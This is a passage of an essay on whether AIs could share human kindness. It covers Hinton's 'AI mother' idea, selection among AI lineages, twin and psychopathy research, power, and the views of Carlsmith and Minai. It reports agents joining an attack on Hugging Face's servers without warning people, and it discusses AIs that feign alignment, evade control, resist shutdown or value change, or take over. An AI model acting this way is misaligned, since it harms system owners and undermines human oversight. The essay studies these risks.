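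Hinton's argument works for an agent that wants people to be well, foresees that it would neglect them without the instinct, and judges removing the instinct by what it wants now. It doesn't cover an agent whose care is only a reaction to distress. A mother bothered only by the sound of her baby crying could wear earplugs instead of helping. The argument also doesn't rule out accidental changes, such as an AI weakening its care as a side effect of improving its planning.

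By October 2026, Hinton was questioning whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would last once the AI could modify its own code, according to EFE's report of his Starmus talk, as relayed by EconoTimes. He still urged them to try. Byrnes has a related doubt about Approval Reward.

*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* raises a different objection. Hinton says that an AI will work out for itself that it has to survive, whereas care would be a preference that people trained into it. The essay predicts that self-preservation will win when the two conflict, because a system can discard a preference more easily than a logical conclusion. But the conclusion depends on the preference, so an AI that reasons "I must survive to look after people" has no reason to survive at their expense. Similarly, a mother who stays healthy for her children's sake may still run into a burning house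 for them. The objection is stronger if the AI also has other goals, because survival would serve those too.

Hinton says that "most" AI mothers would keep the instinct, and accepts that some might go rogue. He told Zhao that people couldn't restrain the rogue ones, so other AI mothers would have to. His proposal also leaves open whether they could, which depends on how caring AIs fare in competition with uncaring ones.

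### Selection among AI lineages

Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled that kind of competition in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI instances with the same inherited policy, such as the successive versions of a company's model. Each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. An instance can put all its resources into making more instances, or it can devote a fraction c of them to a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second choice aligned. The term refers only to behaviour, so an aligned instance need not have anything like a maternal instinct.

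Being useful to humanity doesn't by itself make an AI lineage spread. If its services make people richer and better able to support AI, rival lineages benefit equally without spending resources on helping. The helpful lineage gains an advantage only if people direct their support to the instances that help.

One kind of support is rescue. Instances with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail together, for example because of a hardware shortage or a coordinated shutdown, and may then depend on people to restore them. Growth compounds, so a lineage that nearly dies out in one bad cycle can lose more than it gains in many good ones. Having some instances help people then works like insurance. If people offer only rescue, selection favours a lineage in which this share of instances helps:

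f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, and s is how accurately people target their help, so they rescue a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's ability to restore itself is a, and people's ability to restore it is h. The first term is the value of the insurance, the second is the loss from people rescuing the wrong instances, and the third is the loss from the lineage not needing people. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

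The table uses a 2 per cent chance of failure and, as an invented figure, a cost of 5 per cent.

| Accuracy of people's help (s) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (a/h) | Share of instances that help people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 3% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0% |

With these figures, selection favours no help once accuracy falls below about 78 per cent, even if the lineage can't restore itself. With perfect accuracy, selection favours no help once the lineage's own capacity reaches about 41 per cent of people's.

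Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect. Selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c, where B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output. At 90 per cent accuracy (s = 0.9), a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough to offset a 5 per cent loss of output from helping (c = 0.05). This holds even for a lineage that can restore itself, as long as people keep giving rewards and can still tell who deserves them.

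Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the cost. Maternal care persists in animals because a baby carries half its mother's genes, so mothers who care tend to leave more descendants who also care. Hinton's analogy is weaker for an AI, which shares no genes with people. Accurate human support would have to take the place of kinship.

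That support could fail in several ways. Lineages may put resources into restoring themselves, or become so numerous that a limited amount of human help makes little difference to each. Checking which AIs deserve help takes time and resources, but everyone benefits from the results, so people may leave the checking to others until nobody does it. If the checks are unreliable, harsh penalties can also backfire by favouring AIs that merely look aligned or evade control. Good behaviour established through restrictions erodes after they end unless helping people still benefits the AIs.

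Partial alignment may also not be enough. If 40 per cent of AI activity helps people and 60 per cent harms them with equal strength, the net effect is harmful and grows as AIs multiply. But under the model's assumptions, AIs that can't restore themselves can't drive people to extinction, because a shrinking human population weakens the AIs too.

These results describe a simplified world, and nobody has measured p, c or s for real AI systems. The model assumes that an instance that isn't helping people harms them, but a program that only earns money for its owner often doesn't. Companies also choose what to build and can change an AI system's behaviour much faster than selection would. Hinton complains that competition pushes those choices towards intelligence and away from care, and the model is most relevant if he is right.

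It also suggests how much Hinton's "most" matters. Suppose that a lineage that doesn't care about people starts as a thousandth of all AIs and grows 5 per cent faster than the rest in each cycle. It would match the rest in number after about 142 cycles, or 35 years at three months each. If it grew 50 per cent faster, it would need about 17 cycles, or a little over four years. Hinton's AI mothers could prevent this by withholding resources from the uncaring lineage, but they would have to identify it correctly, and it would benefit from passing for one of them.

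## Where human kindness comes from and when it fails

Hinton chose mothers as his example of care that survives a large difference in power. Byrnes argues more broadly that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. How reassuring this is depends partly on what makes people kind. A designer could copy an innate drive by writing it into a reward function, but would have to reproduce the effects of culture or childhood in some other way. It also depends on how people behave when the usual supports for kindness are missing, since an AI would lack many of them.

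### Drives, shards and culture

Byrnes thinks innate drives are decisive. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that people keep learning all their lives and settle into the habits of thought and action that their reward function favours. Parents have little influence on the outcome because they don't control that function. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts may get a small internal reward 3,000 times a day, each at exactly the right moment. A parent's praise comes a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not even like it. Byrnes allows some exceptions, such as regional accents and childhood phobias, which can last for life.

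Quintin Pope and Alex Turner give learning a larger role in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. For example, when a friend's smile triggers reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. After many such moments, the person has a friendship shard that inclines them to see friends whenever they can, without any gene having to specify friendship.

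Turner argues that genes couldn't specify care for others, because they don't determine where in the cortex concepts such as friendship, death or status will form. Even if the concept of a person usually forms in about the same place, he says, a circuit hardwired to that place would connect to the wrong part of the cortex in people blind from birth, whose cortex is organised very differently, and they still care about others.

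Byrnes starts from the same difficulty and proposes a brain circuit for compassion and spite as a way around it. Turner initially estimated a less than 4 per cent chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought. He raised this to 30 per cent in October 2024, after researchers developed gradient routing, a method that steers what a neural network learns about a subject into a chosen part of the network. Genes might steer learning in the brain in a similar way.

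Byrnes's view implies that an AI needs special machinery that keeps rewarding concern for others. If Pope and Turner are right, a few crude rewards and suitable experiences might be enough, but the resulting kindness could be weak in situations unlike those where it formed. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, objects that Pope and Turner's theory neglects top-down influences on learning, which may make values less tied to the situations where they formed. For example, someone who reads about conditions in a distant factory can decide to care about the workers without any smile to reward the decision.

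Millidge accepts much of shard theory but thinks that human values come mostly from language and society. On his account, innate drives anchor a web of associations that people learn largely by predicting what others will say, much as a language model does. Ideas such as fairness developed over centuries, partly because large groups need rules that even selfish members will follow. He also thinks most of what is dangerous in people comes from innate drives for status, power and survival, and would prefer to leave those drives out of an AI.

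Byrnes replies that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to. A teenager takes up skateboarding because the classmates she admires do it, and ignores the hobbies of those she doesn't. Nor do children become kind because they never notice an alternative, since there is no culture where people are honest because lying has never occurred to them.

### What twins reveal

Twin studies can test part of this disagreement. Byrnes's explainer *Heritability* defines heritability as the share of a trait's variation within a population that comes from genetic differences. By this definition, the number of arms people have is barely heritable, even though genes build arms, because most people with fewer than two lost one in an accident. Divorce is heritable, although no gene codes for it.

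The simplest method compares identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half:

A = 2(r₁ − r₂)

C = 2r₂ − r₁

E = 1 − r₁

Here r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ is the correlation between fraternal twins. A is the share of variation due to genes, C is the share due to growing up in the same home, and E is the share due to everything else, including luck and measurement error. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, genes account for half the variation and the shared home accounts for none.

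Adult personality in rich countries roughly fits this pattern. *Myth*, an Association for Psychological Science article about upbringing, adds that identical twins raised apart resemble each other about as much as those raised together.

Kindness follows a similar pattern, at least in childhood. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) analysed parents' ratings of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins. At age two, genes explained 32 per cent of the differences in how helpful and considerate the children were, and the shared home explained 47 per cent. By age seven, the figures were 61 per cent and 3 per cent. Genes seem to matter less when adults give away real money. David Cesarini and colleagues (2009) estimated that genes explained about 20 per cent of the differences in giving among Swedish twins, though a single decision about money is a noisy measure of generosity.

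Callousness is also strongly heritable. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins to identify the children who showed the least guilt and empathy. Genes accounted for about two thirds of the gap between these children and the average, and the shared home accounted for almost none. Among badly behaved children, genes accounted for 81 per cent of the antisocial behaviour in those who were callous, compared with 30 per cent in the others.

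These results fit Byrnes's view that people are born with drives of different strengths. Some critics think the results refute shard theory. In *The heritability of human values*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller asks how values could be heritable if people build them from experience. According to an estimate in a reply to his essay, describing the brain's reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything one adult wants would take millions or billions. Genes could alter the reward circuitry, and learning would then produce different values.

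Genes can also affect behavior without changing any drive. A child whose genes make them small and weak has more to fear from aggressive people and may learn to be timid. A commenter on *Heritability* suggests that genes might direct attention to things like snakes, so that people notice what is frightening about them and learn to fear them. Twin studies therefore can't show that the inherited part of kindness is a social drive.

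Twin studies also can't measure the effect of anything that everyone in the study shares. If all the children in a country learned kindness from the same stories, schools and laws, that culture would explain none of the differences between them, so a twin study wouldn't detect its effect. The results count against the idea that each family teaches its own children to be kind, but Millidge doesn't claim that.

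### Homes and societies

The family has some influence on callousness. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 families with adopted children. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour were more callous, although they had little or no contact with those mothers. This inherited risk largely disappeared when the adoptive mother gave plenty of praise and encouragement. In 227 pairs of identical twins, Rebecca Waller and colleagues (2018) found that the twin who received harsher parenting was more callous and aggressive. Neither study followed the children into adulthood, when the effects of upbringing usually fade.

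Severe deprivation has longer-lasting effects. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed 165 people whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions. Those who had spent more than six months in an institution still had unusual difficulty with attention and social behaviour as young adults, although about a fifth of them never had these problems. Twin studies rarely include people with such childhoods, so their low estimates of the influence of upbringing apply to homes that are at least adequate.

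Kindness differs greatly between societies. Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, cite a 1975 comparison of children in six cultures, in which 100 per cent of the Kenyan children and 8 per cent of the American children scored above the median altruism score for all six groups. Most American children did help, but less than the others. The Kenyan children had more household work to do, including looking after younger siblings. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) tested adults in 15 small-scale societies with a game in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent of the money, and were higher where people were used to trading and working together.

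Sonne and Gash also cite an estimate that, at the level of populations, culture influences altruism more than ten times as strongly as genes do. The estimate comes from comparing how much neighbouring groups differ in their beliefs and in their genes, so it applies to differences between groups, not to how any one person becomes kind.

This evidence partly supports both sides. Inherited differences explain much of the variation in kindness among children in the same town, while culture explains much of the variation between towns. Neither kind of study can establish what an agent with no social drives would learn from a kind culture. Callous people are the closest thing to a test, because they grow up in the same cultures as everyone else.

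### Callous people and kidney donors

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose core features are a lack of empathy and remorse. According to Sonne and Gash, it affects about 16 per cent of male prisoners in the United States, compared with about 8 per cent of male and 2 per cent of female prisoners in England and Wales. They suggest that culture may explain the difference, but the two prison systems also hold different kinds of people. Psychopathy is much rarer in the general population. Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009) estimated that it affects 0.6 per cent of people in British households.

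Most of these people heard the same moral lessons as their neighbours and can repeat them. This is good evidence that culture alone doesn't make someone care, and Byrnes emphasises it. But the difference may be more complicated than having or lacking a drive. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy as they watched films of hands caressing or hurting each other. Brain areas that respond when a person is touched or feels pain were less active in the offenders than in 26 other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. They seemed able to empathise when asked but rarely did so unprompted. An AI could likewise pass an empathy test because it was asked to empathise, but ignore people's feelings the rest of the time.

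At the other extreme, a few hundred Americans give a kidney to a stranger each year. Their risk of dying from the operation is now about 1 in 10,000, but they also face pain, weeks of recovery and life with one kidney. Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) compared 19 donors with 20 similar people who hadn't donated. The donors had a larger right amygdala on average, and it responded more strongly to frightened faces. Callous people tend to show the reverse, which suggests the two groups are at opposite ends of one scale.

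The samples are tiny, and a scan can't show whether a larger amygdala leads to generosity or results from a generous life. Circumstances matter too. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and Marsh (2014) found more of these donations per head in American states where people reported greater well-being. Still, donors show that ordinary human biology can produce enough concern for a stranger that someone is willing to make a sacrifice. But donors are very rare, so a designer who wanted this degree of concern would be copying an exceptional person, and there is much less evidence about how such people behave in unusual conditions.

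### Who counts as a person

Most people's concern for others depends on who those others are. Nour Kteily and colleagues (2015) showed 201 Americans the familiar drawing of an ape gradually becoming an upright human and asked them to place various groups on it, with 100 as fully human. On average, they placed Americans at about 92 and Muslims at about 78. People who rated a group lower were also more willing to support harsh treatment of it.

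Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske (2006) reported that a brain area involved in thinking about people was less active when students looked at photographs of homeless people and drug addicts, but their experiments had only 22 participants. Psychologists had also reported that people deny outsiders certain human emotions and traits, but later work has challenged the standard interpretation of these findings. Florence Enock and colleagues (2021) found that their participants denied outsiders pleasant human emotions and traits but readily attributed unpleasant ones, such as jealousy and spite, to them. This looks more like dislike than a failure to see outsiders as human.

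Tage Rai and colleagues (2017) found that people who thought of a victim as less than human were more willing to harm that person for money. Seeing the victim this way didn't make them more willing to harm someone they thought deserved it, since revenge only makes sense against somebody who can understand and suffer. Human cruelty therefore has at least two sources, a lack of concern and a desire for revenge. An AI without spite, which is what Byrnes would build, wouldn't seek revenge, but it could still harm people who were in its way if it had never cared about them or had stopped caring.

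People's concern for others has also spread to strangers. Slaves objected to slavery, and Gregory of Nyssa preached against it in the fourth century, so a commenter on one of Byrnes's essays goes too far in saying that almost nobody objected until the 18th century, although many people saw its cruelty every day. But the British campaign against the slave trade won over hundreds of thousands of people who had never met a slave, largely through pamphlets, sermons and personal accounts. The campaign redirected compassion they already had. Byrnes similarly argues that modern charity for distant strangers draws on an innate force. No movement exists to give every tree an even number of leaves, he argues, because no such force would motivate it.

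### When nobody is watching

Byrnes's imaginary pessimist thinks that people stay decent only while in regular contact with others who can judge them. Experiments support the weaker claim that people are less generous when no one can see what they do. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave students $10 and let them pass any part of it to a stranger, in a setup where even the researchers couldn't learn what each student had done. About 64 per cent kept everything. In a 2011 review of such games, most of them less private, Christoph Engel found that 36 per cent of people kept everything and that the average gift was 28 per cent of the money.

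Merely reminding people of being seen probably does little to make them more generous. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2006) reported that people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much for their drinks when there was a picture of eyes above the price list. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) pooled the experiments on such pictures, they found no overall increase in generosity.

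Outside the laboratory, many people are honest even when they could get away with theft. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at front desks in 40 countries. About 40 per cent of recipients contacted the owner when the wallet had no money in it, and 51 per cent did so when it held about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried $94, the rate was highest for that amount. They concluded that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and feel more like thieves when they keep more money. This supports Byrnes's optimist, who hopes that pride in being honest can work without an audience. But these people had always lived among others who could judge them, and no experiment has tested how people behave after decades without such judgement.

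### What power does

Later research has cast doubt on several famous demonstrations that power corrupts. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Thibault Le Texier (2019) went through the archives and found that the experimenters had coached the guards to be harsh. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

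Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) had some people recall a time when they had power over someone, and others a time when someone had power over them. They then asked everyone to draw a letter E on their foreheads. A third of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12 per cent of the second group. When Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated another experiment from the same paper at 20 universities, recalling power had practically no effect on how well people took another's point of view.

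Wealth is a form of power, and the evidence on whether wealthier people are less kind is mixed. Paul Piff and colleagues (2012) reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and pedestrians. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) used large surveys from several countries and mostly found that people of higher social class gave and helped more.

Experiments that give people real control over others' money are more convincing. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how much they and their followers earned. Some options gave the leader more but reduced the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders chose these options more often if they had more followers or more options to choose from. A second study, of 240 people, followed leaders over several rounds. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but over time their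 honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

This pattern should worry someone who plans to test an AI's character before giving it authority. However, the sums were small, and every leader knew that the game would soon end. Dictators provide evidence with higher stakes, but people who seize a country are not a random sample, and they also have enemies. One forum commenter argues that no ruler has ever been truly secure, and that one with an obedient superintelligence could improve everyone's life while giving up almost nothing. On this view, such a ruler would need only slightly more goodwill than ill will. That may be right about rulers who feel something for their subjects, but one who feels nothing would have no reason to make even that small effort.

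The treatment of animals is the best example of how humans treat beings with no power over them. People will pay for surgery on a cat, but they also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after short lives in crowded sheds. Eggs from hens kept in better conditions cost a little more, and many shoppers still buy the cheaper ones. Few of these shoppers wish hens harm, but they rarely think about the hens' suffering, and when they do, they have a reason to think about something else.

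### A human character without human circumstances

Byrnes's argument depends on how much "sufficiently human-like" has to include. An AI could have exactly the motives of a good person and still be in a position that no good person has ever occupied. The good that humans have achieved came from a large number of people with roughly equal abilities, none of whom lived for more than about a century. A cruel king could be overthrown, and he would eventually die. A company might instead run a million copies of one AI, which would all have the same blind spots and wouldn't grow old.

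Having a similar body is probably less essential. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) studied 12 people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. They judged pain from faces about as well as other people did, but tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury and couldn't see the person's face or hear their voice. Their judgements also depended more than other people's on how empathetic they were in general. A person can apparently understand and care about a kind of suffering without having felt it. But these people had known fear, grief and illness, so they had some suffering to draw on. An AI with no bad feelings at all would be a more extreme case.

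It is less clear what an AI would lose by having no childhood. Twin studies suggest that children do about equally well in any adequate home, but the Romanian adoptions suggest that they do need an adequate one. Parents can't reward a kind thought when it occurs, but engineers who could read an AI's thoughts might be able to. They would then have much more influence over its character than any parent has over a child's, so their mistakes would also have larger effects.

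Human kindness shows that caring motives are possible in a capable mind. It is weaker evidence that the same motives would be safe in a far more powerful mind, because people behave worst towards those they dominate.

### Motives that only have to say no

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives may not need to match human ones. He is answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will leave AIs with a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would create a world without value. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could have terrible results if an AI optimises the whole future for them. But instead of building an AI to do that, he wants people to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to go rogue.

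He compares using an image classifier to recognise cats in ordinary photographs with using it to produce the most cat-like image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat will do for the first task but may give a bizarre result in the second. Refusing to go rogue is more like the first task, because the AI only has to recognise forbidden actions and reject them. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which differs from honesty in a few strange cases. If it never meets those cases, or if its behaviour in them is harmless, it is as safe as an honest AI. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little.

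Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it uses human concepts, even if no person has that motive. An AI's desire for paperclips, as people understand the word, would count. Byrnes wants to copy something different, and a motive can be human-like in either sense without being safe. The usual argument for expecting AI takeover applies even to an AI with perfect human values, because it could do more good by taking charge. Carlsmith also notes that people resist being killed or brainwashed. A faithful copy of a kind person might therefore resist its developers when they tried to shut it down or change its values.

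In his framework, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how content it is with its best permitted option, how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants the power it would gain. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares assume takeover will be so easy that even slight ambition is enough to make an AI go rogue. If people restrict what the AI can do, its dislike of the methods and its fear of failure can outweigh considerable ambition. He wants the AI to dislike the action itself, so that it would refuse to tell a lie now even if telling the truth would lead it to tell five lies later.

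Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count each case of bad AI behaviour as evidence but ignore all the good behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. This is fair, but the attack on Hugging Face weakens one of his reassurances. He expects that if some copies of an AI go rogue on strange inputs, developers can get help from the vast majority of other copies. In that attack, more than half of the agents joined in, and hardly any of the rest warned a person. Their apparent motive, curiosity about how their test was scored, was understandable in human terms, but the restraint that should have stopped them from acting on it failed.

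He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange drives in AIs smarter than people, and he hopes that AIs of intermediate ability will help find a better approach before anyone has to rely on such drives.

### As good as a well-behaved human

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues that a generally intelligent agent needs autonomy, imagination and goals of its own to be useful. A nursing home robot, for example, would be worse than useless if it had to ask permission whenever something unexpected happened. He argues that the same qualities also allow an agent to deceive and disobey, so he proposes "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect no more than this from well-behaved humans and trained animals, and Minai thinks they can't expect more from AI.

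The standard works for humans and animals because each of them can do only limited harm. If an AI service made a million decisions a day and 99.99 per cent of them were acceptable, it would still make 100 unacceptable ones every day. People could live with that if the mistakes were rude remarks, but not if one of them could be an attack on a power grid.

Minai acknowledges that AGIs would differ from every animal. People can guess why a bee stings because they also fight back when attacked, but an AGI would not be related to animals, age as they do or share any of their needs. He would make AGIs less strange by giving them more natural drives and architectures, so that people and machines could understand each other. He would also teach values from the start. Developers now train a powerful model on everything and civilise it afterwards, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by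 wolves. Children learn to control tantrums before they are strong enough to do much damage, and he would train an AI in similar stages, with moral lessons suited to each.

Evidence from twins suggests that what parents teach has little effect on adult personality, which counts against this plan. An AI's developers would have more control than parents do, so the plan could still work, but the human precedent doesn't show that it would. Minai concedes that even deep training may fail under stress or bad influence, as it does in people. He also says that humans may be no more able to constrain a far more intelligent AGI than chimpanzees are to constrain humans, so his standard amounts to a hope that the AGI will choose to behave well.

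### Values learned from text

Others think AI may already have better values than most people, without any human drives. The commenter who raised the history of slavery would rather the world be ruled by a being with the morality of Claude Opus than by a randomly selected human. He thinks the most admirable human values come from reflection, argument and writing, which language models learn from directly, and that raw social instincts are much narrower. He also thinks a safe AI must be more saintly than any living person.

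Another commenter guessed that if Byrnes spent a day thinking about how the future should go, his conclusions would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. He expected that most people, if they had much longer to reflect, would end up closer to Byrnes than to the model because they share Byrnes's innate drives, but he was only about 70 per cent confident. He added that it would still be a bad idea to put such a model in charge. A third commenter thought the comparison misguided, because Anthropic built Claude to be a helpful and honest assistant, not to supply ideals for running the universe.

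Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, but doubts that this will last as training shifts from imitation towards reinforcement learning. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are determined and willing to bend rules, since gentle ones would be easy for adversaries to manipulate.

A model that answers moral questions well may not act on its answers, just as a psychopath may not. The agent that objected to harming Hugging Face's servers had evidently learned the right value, but gave it up when another agent argued with it.

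*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how such values might wear away. In each situation, the agent either pursues its task or follows a rule of conduct, and it learns from experience how often each choice is rewarded. As an example with invented figures, suppose an agent starts with no preference and people reward it for following the rule in 90 of its first 100 experiences. It will then follow the rule about 89 per cent of the time. Its developers then train it with rewards only for the task. After 10 rounds, it breaks the rule 19 per cent of the time instead of 11, and after 81 rounds it breaks the rule more than half the time. If it had first had 1,000 experiences with people in the same proportions, reaching that point would take 801 rounds.

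This protection depends on how much the agent remembers. If it remembers only its last 100 experiences, about 45 rounds are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long it spent with people beforehand. A permanent prohibition would withstand any amount of further training, but it would also stay in place if it were found to be a mistake. The model describes an idealised learner that counts its rewards, and Brennan and colleagues have tried it only on small neural networks, so the figures for a real language model could be very different.

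The model also lacks an innate drive that Byrnes thinks people have, which makes cruelty unpleasant. When a person takes a job that rewards only results, this drive may keep operating even if the employer never objects to cruelty. An agent whose conduct depends entirely on past rewards has no such drive to reinforce it. Developers could reinforce good conduct by continuing to reward it during all later training, including training meant only to make the agent better at its work.
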